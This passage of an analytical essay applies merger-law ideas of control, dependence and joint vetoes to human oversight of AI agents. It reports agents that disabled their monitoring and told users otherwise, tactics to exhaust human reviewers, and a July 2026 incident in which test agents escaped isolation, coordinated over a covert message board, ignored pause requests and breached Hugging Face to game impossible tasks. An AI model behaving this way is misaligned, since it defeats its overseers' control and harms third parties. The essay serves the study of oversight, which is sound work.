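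Some of their indicators are easy to misread. Yu and colleagues found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, probably because requests were waiting longer in a queue. Someone who saw only the delay in a log would have inferred that reviewers were taking more care. The indicators are also easy to fake. A bank could tell its staff to wait thirty seconds before each approval and to send back one request in fifty. Hsu and colleagues also suggest periodic planted errors, which a bank would find harder to fake, provided that someone else chooses them. The draft sets no thresholds, so a bank and its supervisor could read the same log and disagree about the tier.

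The proposal also contains something like the Commission's forecast. A profile is valid for a limited period, and changes such as a new model or wider permissions can void it. For human review, this caution is justified even when the new model is better. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people who monitor a competent automated system become slower and more likely to approve its work by reflex. A reviewer's catch rate, measured when an agent made a mistake every day, may fall once the agent makes one a month, even if the reviewer loses no expertise.

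### Raising the rate

Sending a reviewer more requests can reduce an operator's control, as Turan's simulation shows. It assumes that the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, her reliability falls to 60% by the 45th. When the system sent her all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent her only 64% of the actions, even though some dangerous actions then never reached her.

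Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in people. The simulation therefore shows that the best amount of review can be less than full review, but it doesn't show what that amount is. Anthropic's testers started at about 17%, far below perfect reliability, and then got worse.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In Turan's model, if a cautious system passes 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones has about a 40% chance of getting it approved. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out.

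Giving users better information might help more than asking for their approval more often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it altered. It asks permission in advance only for certain sensitive files, such as those that contain passwords, because a leaked password can't be made secret again, while most other changes can be undone until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The user reads one list of changes instead of hundreds of commands, but a tired user can still skim the list.

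Operators can also add a second reviewer, human or automated. The Commission's interest in links between shareholders is relevant here, because a second reviewer adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's test, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. People might do better if they saw only the few cases the classifier was unsure about, but Anthropic did not test this.

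## Dependence on the agent one is meant to control

A reviewer who reads every request and has a working veto may still let bad work through because she can no longer manage without the agent. Similarly, under merger law, a party with no votes in a company can, in exceptional cases, control it because the company depends on that party.

### Control without votes

The European Commission gives two examples of economic dependence that may confer control: very important long-term supply agreements, and credit from a supplier or customer. Both must be combined with structural links, such as a minority stake. A bakery that buys all its flour from one mill is not under the mill's control. If the mill had also lent the bakery money for its ovens and owned a fifth of its shares, officials would look more closely.

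The dependence also has to last. In CCIE/GTE (1992), the Commission found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary. A contract can confer control without any shares, but only if it runs for a very long time and gives power over the company's management and resources similar to what shares would give. The Commission has accepted terms of eight years and of ten to fifteen years, but not a term of three years.

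A company can become so dependent on its financier that the financier controls it. Sokol and Rhee's *Control Capture and Competition* recounts the failure of Warren Seed & Grain, which ran a grain elevator. Cargill, a much larger grain company, financed Warren's operations and received 90% of the grain Warren sold for cash. Warren needed Cargill's approval to pay a dividend or to spend more than $5,000 on improvements, and Cargill decided that Warren needed "very strong paternal guidance". Warren collapsed owing $3.6 million to Cargill and $2 million to other creditors, who sued Cargill. In 1981 a Minnesota court held that Cargill had de facto control of Warren and was its principal, the legal term for someone on whose behalf another acts.

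This was agency law, but Sokol and Rhee want American merger review to cover such arrangements too. They list five signs that one firm controls another through a contract: the weaker firm gets nearly all its business from the contract; it would be critically vulnerable if the contract ended; it relies on the other firm for money, management or product development; the contract largely dictates how it operates; and it cannot freely look for other partners.

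### Microsoft and OpenAI

When the Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it assessed whether their arrangements made OpenAI dependent enough for Microsoft to influence or control OpenAI's commercial policy. It examined Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

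Microsoft had few formal rights as an investor, but the authority found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. That position weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors, and arranged a credit line with a group of banks.

Supplying computing power gave Microsoft a stronger hold over OpenAI. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The authority concluded that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and might make OpenAI less inclined to act independently. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and the agreements restricted what OpenAI could do with it commercially. In 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with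 a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have accepted it.

The authority opened its investigation because of Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. It decided that Microsoft had influenced events but had not driven them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did and had little direct contact with the board afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition in which a large majority of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

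The board's position is the most instructive part of the episode for human control of AI. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, one of the most important powers on the Commission's list of strategic decisions. It used that right and nobody disobeyed, but it reversed the decision four days later because OpenAI could hardly continue without its staff.

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, which let it offer to supply the capacity before OpenAI turned to another provider. It also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The changes reduced Microsoft's power over OpenAI without altering anyone's votes, because OpenAI could now get capacity elsewhere.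 The authority gave these changes particular weight when it concluded that Microsoft's influence fell short of control.

OpenAI at first told the authority that Microsoft could not exercise even material influence over it, but later in the investigation it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its power over critical inputs. A dependent party may not see how dependent it is, or may prefer not to say, so people's assurances that they could manage without their AI agent are weak evidence that they could.

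### Dependence that stays below the threshold

The two companies have renegotiated twice since the decision. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured OpenAI and lost its right of first refusal, while OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026).

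Vaithyanathan (2026) argues in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that OpenAI remained dependent, but that its dependence turned into a disclosed stake and new contractual rights, and stayed below the threshold for control at each stage. Authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. Merger law tests for a single acquisition of control, whereas power over AI developers builds up through partial stakes, computing contracts and access to boards.

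The changes of April 2026 fit this account less well, because they loosened OpenAI's ties further. Vaithyanathan also concedes that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would catch ordinary investments. But the point about gradual accumulation holds for people who use agents. A user who adopts an agent for scheduling, then for routine replies, then for everything except letters to the dean, may never take a step that looks like giving up control. Officials need a threshold in merger law to know which deals they may review, but an operator can track dependence as it grows without one.

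### The owner who cannot enforce its position

Paragraph 78 of the European Commission's guidance has the most direct lesson for AI agents. It covers a majority shareholder who depends heavily on a minority shareholder. Suppose a pension fund owns 70% of a vaccine plant and a drug company owns 30%. Only the drug company knows how to run the process, and its engineers run the plant. The fund can win every vote, but it has nobody to carry out a plan the drug company rejects. The Commission says that such an owner "will not be able to enforce its position" and treats the two as sharing control in fact, even though a purely legal assessment might give the majority owner sole control.

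The research leader could end up in the fund's position. After two years, her AI secretary handles all her correspondence. Its files record which journalist she promised an interview and which student has an extension, and she has stopped keeping track. She pays for the service and sets its general aims, much as a financial investor would. She can still refuse any email, replace the model or switch the agent off, but each would leave her with work she no longer knows how to do.

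One objection is that every owner depends on managers who know more about the business, yet nobody concludes that shareholders have lost control. But paragraph 78 requires that only the minority partner have the know-how, whereas shareholders can usually hire another manager with similar skills. Similarly, if the research leader could move her correspondence to another agent in an afternoon, her secretary's expertise would not threaten her control, however far it exceeded her own.

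The Commission takes a similar view of casting votes. A parent company whose vote breaks ties would normally have sole control of a joint venture, but control can still be joint if the parents depend on each other so much that this parent is unlikely to use its casting vote. A rule that "the human has the final say" gives a person something like a casting vote, but she may depend on the agent too much to use it.

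### Where the dependence comes from

Dependence can lower the effective veto rate even if the agent obeys every refusal. A reviewer who has lost her skills, or who knows only what the agent tells her, is less likely to notice harm. If she does notice it, she may let it pass because she would lose too much by refusing.

The worry about lost skills predates AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to agents, citing research that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. Beginners may fare worse than experts because they may never acquire the skills needed to judge the agent's work. For example, a new research leader who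 has had an AI secretary since her first day has no old habits to fall back on.

The evidence is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's studies, some of which concern chatbots or older kinds of automation rather than agents. One much-discussed study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions across many steps that a person has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect oversight of agents to be harder, but it does not show how much skill people lose over several years or how quickly they could regain it.

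Dependence on the agent's own account of its work can develop much faster. Suppose the research leader stops reading individual emails and asks her secretary for a summary every Friday. She then learns about its mistakes only if it reports them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or hid failures by substituting other sources or fabricating files. One of the OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring also told its user that the monitor was still there.

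Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and one remedy is to have outside auditors check the accounts. The equivalent for agents, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The log has to come from the software that runs the agent's tools, because a log the agent writes is still its own account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations from the agent would not be enough, because explanations can be wrong and can increase trust the agent has not earned.

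The cost of replacing an agent determines how much bad work a sensible user will put up with. Suppose the secretary's mistakes cost the research leader four hours a month more than a better agent's would. Moving to the better agent would take her 60 hours, mostly spent reconstructing promises and explaining who her correspondents are. If she looks a year ahead, she would save 48 hours by switching and spend 60, so she keeps the worse agent. In general:

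extra cost she tolerates each month = cost of replacement ÷ number of months she looks ahead

Here she would tolerate up to five hours a month. If she had kept her own record of promises and contacts, replacement might take only 24 hours, so she would tolerate two hours a month and would switch. If she let the replacement time grow to 120 hours, she would tolerate ten hours a month.

She makes a reasonable choice in each case, yet she has still lost some control. The pension fund also acts reasonably when it gives way to the drug company. Both have lost the ability to insist on something better without giving up more than they are willing to. The formula applies to replacing the agent altogether. Refusing one email is a much smaller sacrifice, provided that she can still write it herself.

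The difficulty of replacement is probably the easiest of these causes to reduce. OpenAI reduced it by finding other suppliers, and an operator can do so by keeping records in a form that another agent could use. But a partial alternative leaves some dependence in place. After January 2025, OpenAI could train models on other companies' computers but still needed Microsoft's for its API.

### A real possibility of contesting decisions

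Under paragraph 81 of the guidance, a parent that leaves a joint venture's daily management to a more expert partner still shares control only if it keeps a real possibility of contesting the partner's decisions. Otherwise, the expert partner has sole control.

For the European Commission, this possibility comes from equal votes, rights to appoint people to decision-making bodies, or vetoes over strategic matters. The research leader has stronger rights over her secretary than any of these. They may not be enough, because the majority owner in paragraph 78 also has strong rights and still cannot enforce them. A standard for agents would therefore have to cover whether a person has the means to contest a decision. She would need information that did not come from the agent, enough knowledge to judge it, and some way to get the work done if she refused.

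The research leader would not need to match the agent's skill, just as the pension fund does not need to be able to make vaccine. The fund needs someone who can tell it whether the drug company's plan is sound. The research leader may only need to understand the few decisions that matter most, such as what to tell journalists, and could leave scheduling meetings to the agent permanently.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, to preserve this much skill, people could regularly do the work without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks, or record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Recording their view first also counters anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first answer one sees. All these measures take time that the agent was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

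An organisation can spread this burden across its employees. They don't all need to keep every skill, but the organisation has a problem if none of them understands the work well enough to oversee it. It can check by switching the agent off for a day, when this is safe, and seeing which tasks nobody can do. A second AI system could also advise the research leader, as an engineer might advise the fund. She would then depend less on the secretary, but she would also depend on the adviser, whose work she may be no better able to judge.

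### When the agent wants nothing

An AI agent is only partly comparable to a minority partner. The drug company has its own interests and a legal right to withdraw its engineers. It can therefore bargain with the fund, which is why they legally *share* control. An AI agent owns no shares and has no legal right to refuse, and whether it has anything comparable to interests is disputed. If it has none, it is misleading to say that the research leader shares control with it, because she has nobody to reach agreement with.

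The research leader may still have lost control. Control that one party loses need not pass to another. Merger law recognises companies that nobody controls, such as one with three equal shareholders where a different pair can form the majority each time. The research leader tolerates bad work because of what she would lose by changing agents, whether the secretary is ambitious or indifferent.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make this worse without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. A tired or deskilled reviewer tends to approve work that is confident, fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce more of this work. It is harder to scrutinise, and reviewers will lose still more of their ability to judge. Mitchell and colleagues present this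 loop as a possibility and have not measured it in deployed agents.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if no AI system ever seeks power and people keep their votes and property. This describes a possible future, and a critic can reply that people could use their votes and property rights to keep institutions responsive. The case of the majority owner in paragraph 78 suggests that this would be harder if voters and owners no longer understood how the institutions worked and could not run them without AI.

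Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that other parties may stop depending on people. Dependence between companies often runs both ways, which gives each side some protection. OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers, but Microsoft also earned revenue from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts that revenue at $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would therefore lose a lot of revenue if it broke with OpenAI. The research leader's secretary, by contrast, loses nothing if she stops using it, and its supplier would lose only one subscription.

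## Control shared among developers, deployers and users

The research leader shares power over her AI secretary with a developer and a deployer. The developer trained the model that runs it. The deployer, a software firm, turned the model into a secretary by choosing its tools and writing its standing instructions, and the research leader gives it work. Each of the three can stop it from doing certain things, but it isn't obvious which of them controls it, or whether any does. Companies with several powerful shareholders raise the same problem. Under merger law, such a company may have one controller, several joint controllers or none.

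### Equal votes, vetoes and casting votes

Parent companies that jointly control a business must agree on its strategic decisions because each can block them. If they have equal votes, they don't need a formal agreement. If they sign one, the European Commission expects it to keep them equal, for example by giving each the same number of directors.

Parents with unequal shares can have joint control too. Suppose one parent has 70% of the votes and the other 30%, and the venture's statutes require 75% to pass the budget and the business plan. The smaller parent can then veto either one.

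A casting vote normally gives its holder sole control, but the Commission recognises cases in which the vote has little practical value. Mutual dependence between the parent companies may make the holder unlikely to use it. The vote may be available only after several rounds of arbitration, or only on a very limited range of subjects. Using it may also trigger a put option, which lets the other parent sell its shares to the holder and can impose a serious financial burden on the holder.

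### Three equal shareholders

Suppose shareholders A, B and C each own a third of a company and elect a third of its directors, and the board decides by simple majority. A and B can pass a budget that C opposes. B and C can then approve a factory that A opposes, and A and C can appoint a chief executive B opposes. Each shareholder would win two of the three votes and be unable to block the other. The European Commission considers that nobody controls such a company, alone or jointly, because the majority coalition changes from vote to vote.

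A different voting rule or an agreement between shareholders could change this without anyone buying a share. If strategic decisions needed 70% of the votes, any two shareholders would fall short with 67%, so each of the three would have a veto and they would control the company jointly. If A and B instead signed a pooling agreement to always vote the same way, they would win every simple majority vote and have joint control, leaving C with none.

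Voting rules matter just as much when several people review an agent's actions. In the following invented example, each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can approve | 49% | 0.01% |
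| Two of three must approve | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14% |

If the agent needs only one approval and can ask each reviewer in turn, adding a second and third reviewer more than doubles the harm that gets through. Requiring all three to approve gives each of them a veto, as in joint control. This stops nearly all harmful requests, but it also stops one in seven harmless ones and takes up three people's time.

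The merger test looks for particular controllers, because merger officials need to know which businesses a deal brings under common control. It can therefore miss control by a group. Under the majority rule, the reviewers control the agent together although none of them controls it alone, much as a shareholders' meeting can run a company that no shareholder controls. The rule lets through half as much harm as a single reviewer with full control. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm can rely on a group, as long as the group votes.

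### Three parties and one secretary

The parties behind the AI secretary make separate decisions about it instead of voting. The developer decides how the model behaves and when to replace it, the deployer decides which tools and files it can use, and the research leader decides what to ask for. For the secretary to email an unpublished result to a co-author, the developer must have made a model that will send it, the deployer must have allowed attachments, and the research leader must give the instruction, so any of the three can block the email.

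This isn't joint control, because the developer, deployer and user don't have to reach an agreement. Two parent companies that disagree about a joint venture's budget must negotiate to avoid deadlock. If the deployer forbids attachments, the research leader can't force it to negotiate by blocking its business. She can only accept the restriction or cancel her subscription. The deployer probably has just as little bargaining power with the developer, unless it is a very large customer.

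### The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly ranks developers, deployers and users. Under the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Deployers, whom OpenAI calls "developers", direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the deployer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

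OpenAI uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. Before the latest revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user who asks the model to make fun of them will generally get their way, because the rule against abuse is only a default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in practice, so this explanation probably still holds in outline.

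The ranking comes closest to sole control with delegated powers. OpenAI delegates much of its authority to deployers and users, on terms that it writes and can change. This isn't joint control, because neither deployers nor users can veto OpenAI's hard rules. Nor does OpenAI have a casting vote in the usual sense, since a casting vote breaks ties between parties who are otherwise equal.

It seems best to treat OpenAI's model separately from an agent built on it. OpenAI has sole control of the model, while power over the agent is divided. OpenAI may decide very little about a particular agent, since it describes the rules that nobody else can override as a relatively small set, mostly prohibitions. Merger law discounts a casting vote that covers only a very limited field, and it doesn't treat a state as controlling every company whose products it regulates. This argument against OpenAI's control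 has some force for the AI secretary, because the research leader and the deployer settle what it may tell journalists. But OpenAI also decides how long the list of hard rules is, and it can retrain the model, which is more like choosing a company's managers than regulating its products.

Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should also remain correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

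### Many overseers and no controller

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents while acting as their developer, deployer and user. It was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

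Several people at OpenAI had already seen parts of the problem, according to the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test where agents were passing messages this way, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

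The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had the right to stop the tests, and some of its staff knew that the agents were communicating, but those staff seem not to have had the authority to act on what they knew.

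This is worse than the position of the three equal shareholders, who can't control the company individually but do vote on its budget. At OpenAI, each group dealt with its own alert or fault, and apparently nobody had to decide whether the tests should continue while the agents could talk to one another.

In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

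### Looking behind the formal holder

An investment fund is usually only a vehicle, like a firm that signs the papers for a hidden buyer. Outside investors supply the money, but control usually belongs to the investment company that set up the fund. That company may exercise control through an advisory agreement, even if it doesn't own the partner that formally manages the fund. The European Commission identifies the real controller from evidence such as contracts, sources of finance and family links.

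Operators can investigate chains of AI agents in a similar way. Suppose the secretary asks a travel agent program to book a trip, and that program has a third agent make the payment. The third agent holds the credit card but decides almost nothing. To find out who makes the decisions, an operator would need a record of who gave each agent its task, whose credentials it uses and who pays for its computing power. If the research leader's instructions reach the third agent unchanged, she may control the whole chain through the secretary.

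A person's instructions may be lost or changed as they pass between agents, and other agents may add their own. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had formally given every agent its task, but many agents were also taking work from one another. The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

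Some of these messages strongly affected what other agents did. OpenAI reports that one agent was reluctant to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't call for it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code. An official who looked only at the formal assignment would have found OpenAI's test but missed the message that led the agent to act.

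Even so, the coordinator probably didn't control the other agents in the merger-law sense. A company that serves as a vehicle complies with the decisions of whoever is behind it. But some agents on the board refused to take part in the attack, and others ignored requests to pause. The coordinator's share of assignments also fell from about 20% to about 5% as other coordinators became more active.

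Another difference is that, in merger law, the search for a controller leads to a person or an undertaking that the Commission can hold to account. Here, it led from one agent to another, and no human had directed the attack. OpenAI could still be responsible for the attack, but the chain of instructions from its staff to its agents had broken.

### Acting together without an agreement

Shareholders can have joint control without vetoes or a pooling agreement if their common interests are so strong that they wouldn't vote against each other. The European Commission considers this very exceptional, and less likely the more shareholders there are. Joint control of this kind is more plausible if each shareholder contributes something vital, such as a technology or local know-how. A shared wish for a good return on their money is normally not enough.

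METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They had a strong common interest, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. They also contributed different things, with some searching for credentials, some looking for weaknesses and some coordinating the rest. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

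Large numbers may offer much less protection against collective action by AI agents than by shareholders. The Commission's reasoning implies that 1,200 separate parties should hardly ever act as one, but it depends on each new shareholder bringing its own interests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, so adding more of them added little variety. OpenAI also thinks the agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate came from training in which it had taught models to work together.

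Copies of a model may not always band together. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board. But of those that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These figures are estimates. To read the records, METR relied heavily on AI agents that ran on one of the models involved in the attack.

The agents also went beyond following parallel interests by developing rules for assigning work, asking others to hold back and vetoing plans. By the time of the attack, their arrangement therefore had some features of a loose pooling agreement. The vetoes didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Under merger law, that would not count as an effective power to block.

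### Overseeing agents separately or together

The incident doesn't show that monitoring each agent separately fails to catch what agents do together, because OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what had happened, but it is plausible, because many agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task.

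It does show that such monitoring could miss collaboration between agents. A monitor that reads one agent's record may detect a broken rule but not who gave the agent its orders or how many others are helping. If ten agents each copy a tenth of a confidential file, each copy might look too small to matter. OpenAI designed the tests on the assumption that the agents couldn't communicate. METR reconstructed the collaboration by matching messages on the board with the agents that had written and read them.

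In merger cases, if several companies in a group each hold part of a controlling stake, the European Commission normally attributes the whole stake to the company that controls them. An operator could likewise assess agents together whenever they can reach a common channel, especially if they run on the same model. It would add up what the agents can access and what they have done, and would need a way to stop all of them at once. Stopping a whole group would also interrupt agents that had done nothing wrong, so the operator might reserve this for serious alerts.

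OpenAI could in principle have done this in July because it ran every agent involved. Other operators often can't. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs all the agents, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. These roughly resemble sole control, joint control and no control, although an organisation that accepts shared rules doesn't necessarily get a veto over them. With each step away from a single organisation, any one operator can apply fewer of the possible safeguards by itself.

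Hugging Face had no authority over the agents that attacked it. It shut them out of its systems on 13 July, but it couldn't stop them from running. They continued to attack OpenAI's infrastructure until 19 July, and OpenAI didn't connect their activity to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. The research leader will have a milder version of this problem if her secretary negotiates interviews with a journalist's AI agent. She can restrict what her own agent discloses, but she can't inspect or stop the journalist's. To have any say over what that agent does with her answers, she will need an agreement with the journalist.

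## When a change in control should be reviewed

Under merger law, the European Commission reviews control of a company only when that control changes, because a change can alter competition. A family can therefore own a company for a century without such a review. People who oversee AI agents could likewise re-examine a control arrangement when it changes, provided they know which changes warrant a review.

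### Changes that last

EU merger review covers only lasting changes of control. According to the European Commission, an agreement with an end date can bring about a lasting change if the parties can renew it or it runs long enough.

Officials disregard some short stages before a final result. Suppose three brewers buy a fourth together to divide up its breweries. They jointly own the whole company for a while, but officials review only what each brewer ends up with, as long as the division is legally binding and certain to happen soon, normally within a year. Officials also disregard a start-up period in which two parent companies share control of a business, if they have a binding agreement that one of them will then take over. The Commission once accepted start-up periods of up to three years, but in 2008 it decided that joint control for that long could affect the market, and it now generally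 allows up to one year.

A buyer can't hide an acquisition by adding a short interim stage. If a bank buys a business to hold it for the real buyer, the Commission treats the bank's purchase as the first step of the real buyer's acquisition.

This tolerance for short stages suits agents badly, because what an agent can do during a change matters more than how long the change lasts. Suppose the research leader lets her AI secretary send emails without approval during her two-week holiday. Under merger law, this change would count as temporary and not be reviewed, because two weeks are too short to change the structure of a market. But the secretary could leak an unpublished result on the first day. The OpenAI tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face were also temporary.

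### Changes in the quality of control

Officials may also review a deal that leaves a company under the control of someone who already controlled it. The Commission calls this a change in the quality of control.

| Change | Does merger law review it? |
|---|---|
| From sole to joint control | Yes |
| From joint to sole control | Yes |
| A new party replaces one of the joint controllers | Yes |
| From negative to positive sole control | No |
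| From three joint controllers to two | Normally not |
| From control to no control by anyone | No |

Moving from sole to joint control counts as a change in control because the original owner must now agree with a partner. Replacing a partner also counts, even if the new one has exactly the same rights. The European Commission gives the example of a venture controlled jointly by one of its competitors and a financial investor. If the investor sells its stake to a second competitor, the venture's incentives may change entirely, and the first competitor may behave differently too.

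Under merger law, there is nothing to notify if new shareholders arrive and shifting coalitions leave nobody in control (the last row of the table). This limits the comparison with agents, because people can also lose control of an agent without anyone gaining it. A review of agents would have to cover that change, even though merger law leaves it out.

Control can also change without anyone intending it, as when a partner leaves or a shareholder inherits a controlling stake. Suppose two employees at a firm must both approve an agent's payments. One resigns, and the software starts accepting the other's approval alone, so joint control becomes sole control without anyone deciding that it should. A supplier might also update the agent's model overnight without anyone at the firm deciding to change it. A rule that applied only to the firm's deliberate decisions wouldn't cover either change.

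### Altice and PT Portugal

Lawyers call it "gun jumping" when a buyer fails to notify a deal in time or carries it out before clearance. The Commission can shorten or waive the wait for clearance on request, after considering the harm delay might cause and the threat to competition.

Electrabel and Marine Harvest bought shares that gave them control before the European Commission had cleared the deals. The telecoms group Altice also acted before clearance, but it did not yet own any shares in its target. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c Commission européenne* (2023), Altice agreed on 9 December 2014 to buy the telecoms operator PT Portugal from the Brazilian company Oi. It formally notified the deal on 25 February 2015. The Commission cleared it on 20 April, on condition that Altice sell two of its own Portuguese subsidiaries, and Altice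 announced on 2 June that it had acquired the shares.

A buyer needs some protection during such a wait, because the seller could let the business run down after agreeing the price. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, accepted this in a speech quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *To Control or Not to Control* (2018). She compared the buyer to someone buying a house, who can insist that the seller not knock down a wall but doesn't need a say in how the flowers are arranged.

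Altice's agreement to buy PT Portugal went well beyond restricting major changes to the business. Oi, the seller, needed Altice's written consent before PT Portugal could sign, end or change a wide range of contracts, or make decisions about its management structure. According to LexBlog, the threshold for contracts was €1 million. That is probably low for a national telecoms operator.

The Commission found that Altice also intervened in PT Portugal's business in seven instances. Digital TV Europe's *Altice to appeal EC ‘gun-jumping’ fine on Portuguese acquisition* (2018) reports that in one of them Altice told PT Portugal how to carry out a marketing campaign. Altice also received information on PT Portugal's performance and future pricing while it still owned competing businesses in Portugal. The Commission learned from the press that executives of the two companies had met, and began asking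 questions a week before it cleared the deal. In April 2018 it fined Altice €62.25 million for each of the two breaches.

According to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun jumping fine* (2018), Altice said in its defence that it had only a right to be consulted on exceptional matters, in line with normal practice. In court, it argued that a true veto must be able to produce a deadlock. It said that if Oi had gone ahead without its consent, the decision would still have been valid, and Altice could only have claimed compensation.

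The judges rejected this argument in November 2023. Oi had to ask for Altice's consent and had to pay if it failed to do so, and the arrangement went further than was needed to protect PT Portugal's value. That gave Altice the possibility of exercising decisive influence. The Commission's guidance describes vetoes in terms of deadlock, but the judges held that those passages were irrelevant to the case.

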